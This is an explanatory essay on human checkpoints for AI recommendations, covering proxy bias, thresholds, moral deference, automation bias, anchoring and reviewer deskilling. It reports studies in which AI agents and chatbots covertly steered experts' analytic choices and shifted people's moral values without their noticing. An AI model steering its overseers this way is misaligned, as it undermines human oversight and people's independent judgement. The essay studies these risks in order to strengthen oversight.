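A system can use correct records, perform as well in practice as it did in tests, treat similar people alike and still recommend the wrong thing. Suppose a child protection program correctly estimates a 25 percent chance that officials will remove a child from home within two years, and recommends an investigation. The mother has just moved into a refuge to escape a violent partner, and has told the staff that she will leave if officials come asking about her child. A more accurate estimate would not settle what to do, because that depends on how the danger to the child compares with the harm an investigation might cause, and on whether an investigation is the right response to this family at all.

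Other people did much of the weighing of interests before the reviewer opened the file. They chose the problem the program would solve, the quantity it would predict, the score at which it would recommend action, and the facts it would leave out. Those choices favour some people's interests over others', and testing the program's accuracy does not reveal them.

### Which problem, and whose

The family in the refuge is in what Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues call a mess, a set of linked problems with different owners. They write that "problems call for solutions, messes for management". The agency's problem is to find children at risk, and the developers built the program to do that. The mother's problem is to stay away from her partner. The refuge has to keep its residents' trust, and the housing office has a waiting list. An investigation might help with the agency's problem but make the mother's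 worse, and if she leaves the refuge, the child's risk goes up too. A flat for the family might protect the child better than any visit, but the program can't recommend one because its developers didn't include housing in the problem they defined.

Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023), in *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, use Aristotle's term for practical wisdom to describe what people add to automated decision-making. A person can ask where a situation begins and ends and what is at stake in it, whereas an automated decision system needs goals that somebody has already set and cannot change its ultimate ones. The difference is smaller than it was in 2023, because a language model will now suggest other ways to frame a case if someone asks. But someone still has to decide whose problem comes first, and a reviewer who can only choose "investigate" or "close" may never think to ask for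 other framings.

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues conclude that managing any mess requires a human being. This follows from their definition of morality as something that belongs to persons, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects that definition. A human checkpoint requires only the weaker claim that the reviewer should know which of the mess's linked problems the system addresses and be able to pass the case to someone responsible for a different one.

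### Cost as a stand-in for medical need

Even when the problem is agreed, developers have to find a quantity in the data that represents it. In the best-known failure of this kind, US health systems used software to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the software at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Patients with scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and for many others a doctor considered whether the extra care would help.

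The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But cost measures the care people receive, which can differ from the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to it. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, they had 26 percent more chronic illnesses. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

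The doctors who made the final choices corrected only a small part of the bias, much less than choosing a better quantity to predict would have. This is not surprising, because a doctor who considers one patient at a time sees a plausible score but can't compare that patient with a white patient who has the same score and fewer illnesses.

The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tested a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84 percent. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, telling it to stop using the software unless it could show that the software did not discriminate.

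Predicting cost is reasonable if the aim of the extra care is to save money. The hospital's staff made a mistake if they read the score as a measure of who was sickest. A caseworker makes the same mistake by reading a forecast of removal from home as a forecast of harm. A reviewer can avoid this mistake only if the screen states in plain words what is being predicted, such as "expected cost of care next year" instead of "risk".

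### The trade-off inside a threshold

A prediction becomes a recommendation when someone sets a *decision threshold*, the score above which the system recommends action. Let p be the probability that harm will happen unless someone acts. Acting when no harm was coming costs A, which in child protection is the distress and intrusion of a needless investigation. Failing to act when harm was coming costs B. The average cost of acting is (1 − p) × A, and the average cost of not acting is p × B. It is therefore better to act when

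p × B > (1 − p) × A

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + B)

If a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless investigation, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. Conversely, a threshold of t implies that a missed harm is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a needless investigation. The table gives this ratio for four thresholds and shows what each threshold would mean for the family with a 25 percent risk.

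| Threshold | How bad a missed harm is, compared with a needless investigation | Recommendation at 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times as bad | Investigate |
| 20% | 4 times as bad | Investigate |
| 35% | 1.9 times as bad | Close |
| 50% | Equally bad | Close |

A reviewer who sees only the word "investigate" cannot tell which of these trade-offs she is approving. If she thinks a missed harm is twice as bad as a needless investigation, her threshold is one in three. She should then close this case, even though she disputes none of the facts behind the recommendation. She needs to see both the 25 percent and the program's threshold to know that her values lead to a different decision. The Douglas County teams never discussed a threshold, so each caseworker could have been applying a different one.

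Sometimes nobody has chosen the trade-off. An agency that can investigate only 100 families a week may set its threshold at the score that produces about 100 cases. If it then loses staff, the threshold goes up, and the agency starts treating a missed harm as less serious than it did the month before.

The simple rule also assumes that acting always prevents the harm. If an investigation protects the child only with probability s, the threshold becomes A/(A + s × B). If B is four times A and an investigation works half the time, the threshold rises from 20 to 33 percent. For the mother in the refuge, A is also unusually large, because a visit might drive her back to her partner. A county-wide threshold that is right on average can therefore be wrong for her, and a reviewer who knows about the refuge has a good reason to override the recommendation.

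Some people would reject the calculation whatever values it used, because it adds up harms to different people, so that enough protection for children can outweigh any amount of intrusion on parents. Someone who believes that the state may not enter a home without specific evidence of abuse thinks parents have a right that no choice of A and B can represent.

### Experts' past choices as advice

Behavioural artificial intelligence technology (BAIT) models the value judgements themselves. *BAIT* (ten Broeke, Hulscher and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, which adapts techniques for forecasting consumers' choices. Specialists list the criteria that matter to a decision. They then decide a series of invented cases that force hard trade-offs, and a statistical model estimates how much weight they gave each criterion. A doctor can enter a real patient's details and see what share of the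 specialists would probably choose each option.

Thoral, de Metz and colleagues (2026), in *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process*, applied this to patients on life support. At two Amsterdam hospitals, 36 intensive care doctors each judged 25 invented patients. They could continue treatment, continue for a trial week or withdraw it. For each option the model adds up the weighted criteria to get a total, V, and then calculates

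share choosing an option = e^V for that option ÷ the sum of e^V for all three options

The weights show how the doctors decided. An extra 15 years of age lowered the total for continuing by 1.85 compared with withdrawing, dividing the odds of continuing by about 6. If the patient or family would most likely find the expected disability unacceptable, the total fell by 3.28, dividing the odds by about 27. The doctors had said in planning sessions that the expected length of stay would influence them, but it had no detectable effect on their choices. A team could learn about its own priorities from such a result, which may be the most valuable use of the method.

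In an earlier study, *Do Treatment Choices by Artificial Intelligence Correspond to Reality?*, Verhoeven, Mulia and colleagues (2025) compared BAIT with real decisions about very premature babies with a severe bowel disease, for whom doctors must choose between surgery and comfort care. They used 40 past cases from a hospital in Groningen, half of which had ended in surgery. A model of 17 local experts matched 85 percent of the decisions, and a model of 62 experts from across the Netherlands matched 80 percent. All three papers have authors from Councyl, the company that develops BAIT.

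To count the matches, the researchers had to convert the predicted percentage of experts who would operate into a yes or no. They recognised that some people would want a low cut-off, to avoid missing a baby who might do well after surgery, while others would want a high one out of concern for the babies' quality of life. To avoid taking sides, they chose the cut-off at which both kinds of mismatch were equally frequent, which was 76 percent for the Groningen model and 89 percent for the national one. But that choice treats both kinds of mismatch as equally bad, which is also a moral position. Three babies who had surgery counted as mismatches, although the Groningen model predicted that most experts (60 to 68 percent) would have operated. Two of them died, and the third had normal cognitive development at the age of two.

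Other mismatches came from what the model left out. One baby received comfort care although the national model put support for surgery at 94 percent. The baby weighed less than 500 grams and had a severe infection and a very low platelet count, and the model's criteria could not fully express how serious this was. Parents' wishes also seem to have counted for more in practice than in the model. Verhoeven and colleagues discuss either removing them from the model, so that the advice is purely clinical, or giving them more weight. Better data would not settle this choice, because it depends on how much say parents should have.

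Matching past decisions shows that the model has captured how these doctors decide. It is evidence of good advice only to the extent that the doctors usually decide well, which the study could not test because nobody can know how a baby who received comfort care would have fared after surgery. The model's advice also depends on whom the developers ask. In the invented cases, the Groningen experts chose surgery 53 percent of the time and the other Dutch experts 62 percent. Thoral and colleagues note that in similar experiments members of the public have been more willing than doctors and nurses to withdraw life support.

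Agreement among experienced people still has value. A doctor who plans to withhold surgery and learns that 95 percent of her colleagues would operate should look at the case again. But colleagues who trained together can share a blind spot. Thoral and colleagues warn that BAIT may reinforce majority opinion and that it cannot explain why a criterion matters. *The Possibility of Normative Moral Decision Making Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis (Vierhout, 2024), argues that relying on the tool could make moral decisions more conservative and push out important motives that are hard to identify.

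Updating the model could make the problem worse. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest feeding real decisions back into the model to keep it relevant. If doctors followed the tool in some of those decisions, the new data will partly reflect its earlier advice, and the model will match doctors' decisions more closely even if those decisions are no better.

### Whether to follow a better adviser

*Moral deference* means adopting a moral view because an adviser holds it, without judging the reasons for oneself. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) summarises why many philosophers object to it. Deference may stunt a person's moral growth, make their views inauthentic and deprive their community of their own contribution. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a priest says so, but sensible to take a physicist's word about states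 of matter.

A defender of deference can reply that these objections are about the person who defers, whereas a reviewer is deciding about somebody else. If a child is injured because a caseworker didn't follow a more reliable adviser, the caseworker's authenticity doesn't help the child. This reply is convincing about moral growth, but it doesn't address the reasons a reviewer owes other people. A parent may ask why officials came to the door, and "the program is usually right" is a poor answer. A reviewer who understands the reasons can also notice when they don't apply, as in the refuge case.

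In *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang argues differently for human involvement. She holds that some options are *on a par*, meaning that each is better in certain respects and neither is better overall, yet they are not equally good. If two careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in one would make it the better choice, but often it doesn't. Chang accepts tossing a coin between options that are uncertain or cannot be compared, but never between options on a par.

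Chang answers that when the reasons for each option do not settle the choice, a person can commit to one option and so create a new reason for it. Someone who commits to becoming a philosopher then has more reason to do that than to become a lawyer. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she maintains that no machine can make this commitment for us. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* explains that people can also drift into an option without committing to it, as many do into relationships.

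Chang expects machines to make more and more choices for people and does not object to this in general, but wants designers to build machines that recognise hard choices and hand them over. Current systems may be unable to do so. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that AI agents that optimise several objectives at once cannot identify options with no common measure of value. Simpler programs have a similar weakness. A program that reduces everything to one score will rank surgery at 0.71 above comfort care at 0.70, so the reviewer must recognise that the choice is hard.

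Commitment makes most sense when people are choosing for themselves. If a caseworker commits on behalf of a stranger's family, the outcome depends on who is on duty, and someone who favors deferring to the program could fairly prefer its consistency. The best answer is to let the people who will live with the result make the hard choices. Verhoeven and colleagues describe a version of this in the care of premature babies. Doctors first decide whether surgery and comfort care are both ethically permissible, and if so, they discuss the options with the parents. In child protection, this will not always work because the parents' interests may conflict with the child's. An agency could instead commit publicly to a threshold, which would at least apply to every family and which the public could dispute.

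The strictest form of the opposing view, *preemptionism*, holds that if an adviser is demonstrably more reliable than you are, its answer should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. The bail study gives this some support, since nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they added their own judgement. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the view for AI systems because they are opaque and give few signs of when they are failing, so a user who has set all other reasons aside is badly placed to notice an error. Lange prefers to treat the output as one reason among others. A reviewer who does this should not double-count facts the system has already used.

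A more basic difficulty with deferring on moral questions is that showing an adviser is more reliable requires a record of correct answers. The bail researchers had one because they could count missed court dates and new crimes, but no such record exists for whether a baby should have had surgery.

Testers can at least check whether an adviser is consistent. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) took everyday dilemmas from an online forum and reworded them. The verdicts of four language models were fairly stable under superficial edits but highly sensitive to changes in the narrator's point of view. An adviser that changes its verdict when the other party describes the same quarrel is unreliable, whichever verdict is right. People are inconsistent too. Later models may pass this test, but a consistent adviser can still be wrong.

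Deferring to a recommendation is therefore much easier to defend for its factual part than for its trade-off. A reviewer may have good reason to accept the 25 percent estimate and still question the 20 percent threshold.

### How AI advice changes moral judgements

People are more willing to follow AI's moral advice than their low trust in it would suggest. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies with over 2,600 participants. People trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, especially when the AI's advice was utilitarian, meaning it aimed at the best total outcome.

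Landes and colleagues gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200 and then learns he could get $300 online. ChatGPT wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from a philosopher. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT, but the advice was equally persuasive whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or the philosopher.

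In a second experiment, with 490 people, some participants first saw the AI give ridiculous answers, such as advising a person with lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. These participants rated the AI far lower than those who had seen it give sensible answers, but its later advice on a dilemma changed their judgements just as much.

The third experiment tested whether people were persuaded by the reasons given with a recommendation. After a bare recommendation to take the selfish option, participants moved about 7 points towards it on a 100-point scale, and adding good reasons had no detectable further effect. When the reasons were absurd, such as the claim that laptops can become sentient, participants moved about 7 points the other way, though the researchers had not predicted this and treat it with caution. They conclude that people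 check whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer. This is discouraging for human review, because a wrong moral recommendation will usually come with plausible reasons.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) likewise found that arguments made little difference in a dilemma about sacrificing one life to save five. The evidence on explanations varies somewhat. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 165 people saw answers that contradicted generally accepted moral norms, and an AI that explained its choices swayed them about as much as a human majority did. Direct argument can have an even stronger effect. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that about a third of participants reversed their judgement when a language model argued against their answers to two classic dilemmas.

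People care about an adviser's reasons when they can choose between advisers. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisers. One recommended the option that fitted a participant's values but gave reasons foreign to that person, one argued from the participant's values to the opposite option, and one matched on both. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their reasons but not their conclusion, in 40 percent of choices. They were warier of letting an AI act for them, refusing all three advisers in 38 percent of those choices, compared with 12 percent of choices about consulting one. The tasks were hypothetical, so the figures may not predict what people do at work.

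A chatbot's influence on people's moral views can outlast the conversation. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from moral rules or from total welfare. Each group shifted towards its chatbot's principles. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.9 to 1.0 standard deviations on measures of rule-based and utilitarian thinking, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.5 to 0.7. Participants answered the same set of dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their answers, although the researchers chose the two-week gap to limit this.

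*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a smaller study of 53 people, found that the shift was larger after two weeks than at first. Participants had not noticed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

These participants were mostly members of the public judging invented cases, and a trained caseworker dealing with a real family may be harder to influence. But she will also see far more recommendations, all based on the same trade-offs. If she gradually adopts the system's values, she will object less often, and her supervisors may mistake this for an improvement in the system. An agency could check for this by having reviewers record a judgement before they see the recommendation, as the Douglas County teams did in discussion, and by including some old cases from before the system was introduced. If the reviewers' first judgements on comparable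 cases move towards the system's threshold over time, the reviewers are losing the independent moral judgement that the agency relies on.

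## Why reviewers approve what they could have questioned

A reviewer may know that a record is old, or that a system often misjudges a certain kind of case, and approve the recommendation anyway. According to CNN's sources, commanders in the war with Iran went ahead despite warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Such lapses come partly from how people respond to automated advice and partly from the time, incentives and practice employers give reviewers.

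### Missed problems and bad advice

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems the system did not flag, or to act on its advice when that advice is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites evidence of both mistakes from aviation and monitoring work. In child protection, a low risk score might lead a caseworker to overlook a bruise described in the case report, and a high score might lead her to investigate a family when nothing in the case report is worrying.

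*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites older research in which experienced physicians examining mammograms failed to overrule between 33 and 48 percent of incorrect advice. These figures alone do not measure automation bias, because the physicians would have got some of those cases wrong without any advice. If doctors missed 30 percent of difficult tumours unaided and 45 percent after wrong advice, the advice would account for only 15 percentage points. A study of electrocardiograms made this comparison and found that physicians who received occasional wrong advice were far less accurate than they were unaided.

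Reviewers also let errors through because correcting them takes work. The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI favourably. An agency that requires a written justification for every override but not for approvals is therefore likely to let more errors through.

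### Anchoring on the first answer

*Anchoring* is the tendency to start from the first figure or opinion one hears and adjust it too little. It can affect reviewers who have no special trust in computers, since a colleague's guess has a similar effect. One common measure is how far people move from their own first estimate towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

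Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40 percent of the cells in a sample are cancerous, sees an AI estimate of 60 percent and settles on 50. The pathologist has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the AI's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, the average was 0.51, so they gave the AI's estimates about as much weight as their own. That is reasonable if the AI is as good as they are. The AI influenced them more under time pressure, which may also be partly reasonable because a hurried expert's own estimate is less reliable, but it makes a rushed reviewer a weaker check on the AI.

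Seeing a recommendation can also change how much evidence a person requires. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared systems that recommend an answer with systems that help people weigh the possible answers themselves. Recommendations made people readier to give a positive answer but no better at telling right from wrong (d′ in signal detection theory). Experts had a higher d′ than novices, but their thresholds for a positive answer shifted just as much.

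People often don't notice this influence. An article in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the prices on property listings. Estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted it, while the agents largely insisted they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

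### Analysts who adopted an AI agent's choices

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for the same effect among experts who work with an AI agent. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* reports their randomised trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with the agent Claude Code, analysing data from a fictional farming cooperative and recommending whether to expand or end an advisory programme.

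The analysis involved four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, and each had two defensible options. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Participants, who did not know about the coin flip, chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, 60 percent of those who had already taken a side switched when the agent disagreed.

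When participants justified their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory does not explain why so few mentioned the agent.

The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The earlier choices seem to have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's leans alone predicted 82 percent of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. So a reviewer who signs only the final recommendation may be approving a conclusion that the agent largely settled several steps earlier.

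None of these choices was an error, so a supervisor checking the analysis for mistakes would have found nothing wrong, and the trial does not give a detection rate. The problem here is closer to that of a value-laden threshold. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) notes that such choices often depend on the experience and values of the person making them.

The researchers had told the agent to take sides, which probably made its influence stronger than usual. The trial used one task with invented data. The participants were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. However, KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so in ordinary use an agent might push all its users in the same direction.

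The participants could have resisted more than they did. In 39 percent of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and in 77 percent the agent gave its view before they gave theirs.

### Judging before seeing the recommendation

One remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation, as the Douglas County teams did. This is a *cognitive forcing function*, a step designed to interrupt automatic acceptance.

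Some experiments support having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI was right about the first two and wrong about the third. People who saw the wrong assessment before judging were less accurate than people who judged first. But the AI had no chance to mislead those who judged first, so this result mainly shows that seeing bad advice first does harm. Two earlier experiments cited by Agudo and colleagues are more direct. In one, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again, and they were most accurate when they made one prediction before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. In the other, people picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate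 in a meal. Those who answered first resisted wrong advice better, though they still followed some of it.

A randomised study of physicians, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, found no such benefit. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes how 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90 percent to 60, then 50, and finally 0. In the last stage, the researchers also mismatched what the physicians heard and saw. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent.

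At the start, the physicians were less accurate than the AI would have been alone, so their review added more errors than it removed. In the last stage, all of the AI's answers were wrong and the physicians were right 58 percent of the time, so they must have rejected at least 58 percent of its answers. Yet only six physicians (12.5 percent) volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 18 (37.5 percent) said so when asked directly. Many seem to have rejected wrong answers one at a time without concluding that the AI had failed.

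The group that judged each sound before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. In the last stage it was right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Because the gap comes from one stage and two small groups, it is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but the study found no sign that it helped. The study tested a single skill in a laboratory, 38 percent of the participants were still in training, and real systems rarely fail so abruptly. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

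The results may differ because some tasks are harder than others. In the Spanish experiment, most of the witness statements pointed clearly to one verdict, so people could judge well unaided. A physician who is unsure about a heart sound may commit to a guess but have little reason to prefer it to the machine's answer. Predicting violence in psychiatry is also hard, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in this task.

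The quality of the AI matters too. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians on written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's answer first, 82 percent when they gave their own answer first, and 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. Moving towards the answers of an AI this accurate usually helps, so the trial provides little evidence about which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

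Everett and colleagues also found that the AI could anchor on the clinician's answer. In a sample of cases where the clinician went first, the AI's supposedly independent answer included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. Agreement from an AI that has seen the clinician's diagnoses is therefore poor evidence that they are correct. It is probably safest for the system to answer without seeing the reviewer's view and to keep its answer hidden until the reviewer has recorded one.

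### When errors are rare

Suppose that a careful check takes five minutes, the system is wrong 1 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 60 percent of its errors. The average checking time for each error caught is

time per check ÷ (e × h) = 5 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6) ≈ 833 minutes

or almost 14 hours. If the developers reduce the error rate to 0.1 percent, it rises to 139 hours, about 23 days of reviewing for six hours a day. For nearly all of that time, a reviewer who skims gets the same results as one who reads, and finishes sooner.

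In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter likewise warn hospitals against relying on doctors' vigilance to make AI safe.

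Detection rates can fall even when reviewers are paying attention, because a good reviewer becomes more reluctant to object as errors get rarer. A supervisor who only counts overrides can't distinguish this restraint from a failure to read the recommendations. To do so, the supervisor would need to know both the detection rate and the false override rate.

### Four pressures to agree

Gonzalez Fabre and colleagues name four pressures that lead people to go along with a system: simplification, speed, ease of justification and the authority behind the system. All four can affect even a reviewer who is paying full attention.

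A system simplifies a decision by reducing a person to a score and the reviewer's task to a click. In Catalonia, officials use a program called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. They see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. According to figures cited by Agudo and colleagues, officials disagree with the program only 3.2 percent of the time, although just 18 percent of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The screen does not show the 18 percent figure. Most of the ratings officials confirm may be sound, so their high rate of agreement does not prove automation bias. But they never have to state their own judgement, so nobody can tell how often it would have differed from the program's.

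Speed is attractive because employers can count finished cases more easily than good decisions. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a large US company's data science test for job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test, so a manager who ranked people by output would have favoured them, but they were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, and they finished less.

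An approval is also easier to justify than an override. A reviewer who wrongly approves can point to the system, while one who wrongly overrides it has to explain a personal choice. Let a be the penalty a reviewer expects for a wrong approval, and b the penalty for a wrong override. A reviewer who wanted only to avoid trouble would override when the probability that the recommendation is wrong exceeds

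b / (a + b)

If a wrong override hurts the reviewer five times as much as a wrong approval, it is in the reviewer's own interest to object only when the probability that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 5/6, or 83 percent. Suppose a wrong approval hurts the people affected ten times as much as a wrong override. For their sake, the reviewer should object once that probability exceeds 1/11, or 9 percent. Between 9 and 83 percent, the reviewer can have a good reason to object and a personal reason to stay silent.

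The authority behind a system includes the institution that bought it and the superiors who expect staff to use it. The Douglas County team was responding to this authority when it feared being overruled because of the score. Such authority may influence reviewers more than an adviser's credentials, which made little difference in the experiments by Landes and colleagues.

### Seconds per decision

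*'Lavender'* (2024), Yuval Abraham's report for +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes reviews so short that the reviewer could hardly have considered the case. It covers a system that the Israeli military allegedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza, and it relies on six anonymous intelligence officers. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man. The sources put the system's error rate at about 10 percent.

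The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The 20-second figure comes from testimony that outsiders cannot check, and it may not describe how every officer worked.

ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) reports, based on company documents, that doctors at the US insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the treatment did not match the insurer's list of approved uses, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the software was a simple sorting tool that did not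 use AI, and that the reviews took place after patients had received treatment.

Reviewing 300,000 claims takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 100 doctors. An insurer that employs far fewer doctors for this work has already decided that they will not read most of the files.

Anyone can make the same calculation for a planned checkpoint. The table assumes that a reviewer spends six hours of each workday on reviews and the rest on breaks, meetings and records.

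| Recommendations per reviewer per day | Time for each |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18 minutes |
| 50 | 7 minutes 12 seconds |
| 200 | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| 1,000 | 22 seconds |

If a proper check takes 10 minutes, because the reviewer has to open the original record and make a phone call, one reviewer can handle 36 cases a day. A system that produces 1,000 recommendations a day would need 28 reviewers. Maven reportedly produced about that many recommendations on the first day of the war with Iran.

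Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. Someone with 1,000 cases could give 950 of them 10 seconds each and still have about four minutes for each of the other 50. This works only if 10 seconds is enough to pick out the cases that deserve more. A reviewer might notice an old date on a record in that time, but would not see a hidden influence on the score.

### Skills that fade

Bainbridge's paper is best known for a broader argument about factories and power stations. Designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave the operators whatever they could not automate, including taking over when the system fails. Operators who rarely run the process by hand get worse at it and find it harder to recall what they know. Yet taking over is likely to need more skill than normal operation, because something has gone wrong. The first operators of an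 automated plant learned by running it themselves, but their successors will not have done so. The Allegheny staff who had screened reports before the county introduced its score were like those first operators. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested for skill loss in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the tool, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of the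 earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones.

This is what Bainbridge's argument predicts, but the study was not randomised, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors were also busier in the second period. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the fall. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the tool to point things out. If so, some practice without it might restore their performance fairly quickly, whereas learning the skill for the first time would take much longer.

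Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence includes studies of weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and "approval fatigue" among people who must keep authorising an agent's steps. They worry especially about people who learn a job with AI from the start and never learn to check its work.

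Their paper argues for a position, and the studies it cites measure quite different things. One found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which doesn't show that a reviewer will miss more errors. The Transmitter describes another study, in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer aid. The six most skilled readers became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. This shows that the tool interfered with their reading while they used it, but showing skill loss would require finding a decline when they worked without it. The evidence that people perform worse when given wrong or distracting advice is strong, while the evidence that they lose the underlying skill is suggestive. The colonoscopy study is one of the few to measure that loss in real work.

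### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Training, the usual remedy, improves reviewers' knowledge of where a system fails more than it improves their attention. There is less reason to think it protects them against anchoring, since experts in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* shifted their thresholds as much as novices did, and retrained Patriot crews still made similar errors in later tests.

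The pathologists relied on the AI more when they had to hurry, which indirectly supports giving reviewers more time. But reviewers may not use a compulsory delay to think about the case. The delay is more likely to help if they have to do something during it, such as writing down why the recommendation might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which a step of this kind reduced over-reliance. However, people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, so busy reviewers may look for ways around them. An agency could reserve such steps for irreversible decisions.

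Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention. This is plausible because attention tends to decline after about half an hour of watching for rare events, although that finding comes from research on monitoring, not trials with people who review AI. Rotation would help more if reviewers spent part of their time making the same decisions without the system, which would also keep their skills in use. But each change of shift risks losing information, as when the new crew of the USS Gettysburg did not know about a malfunction.

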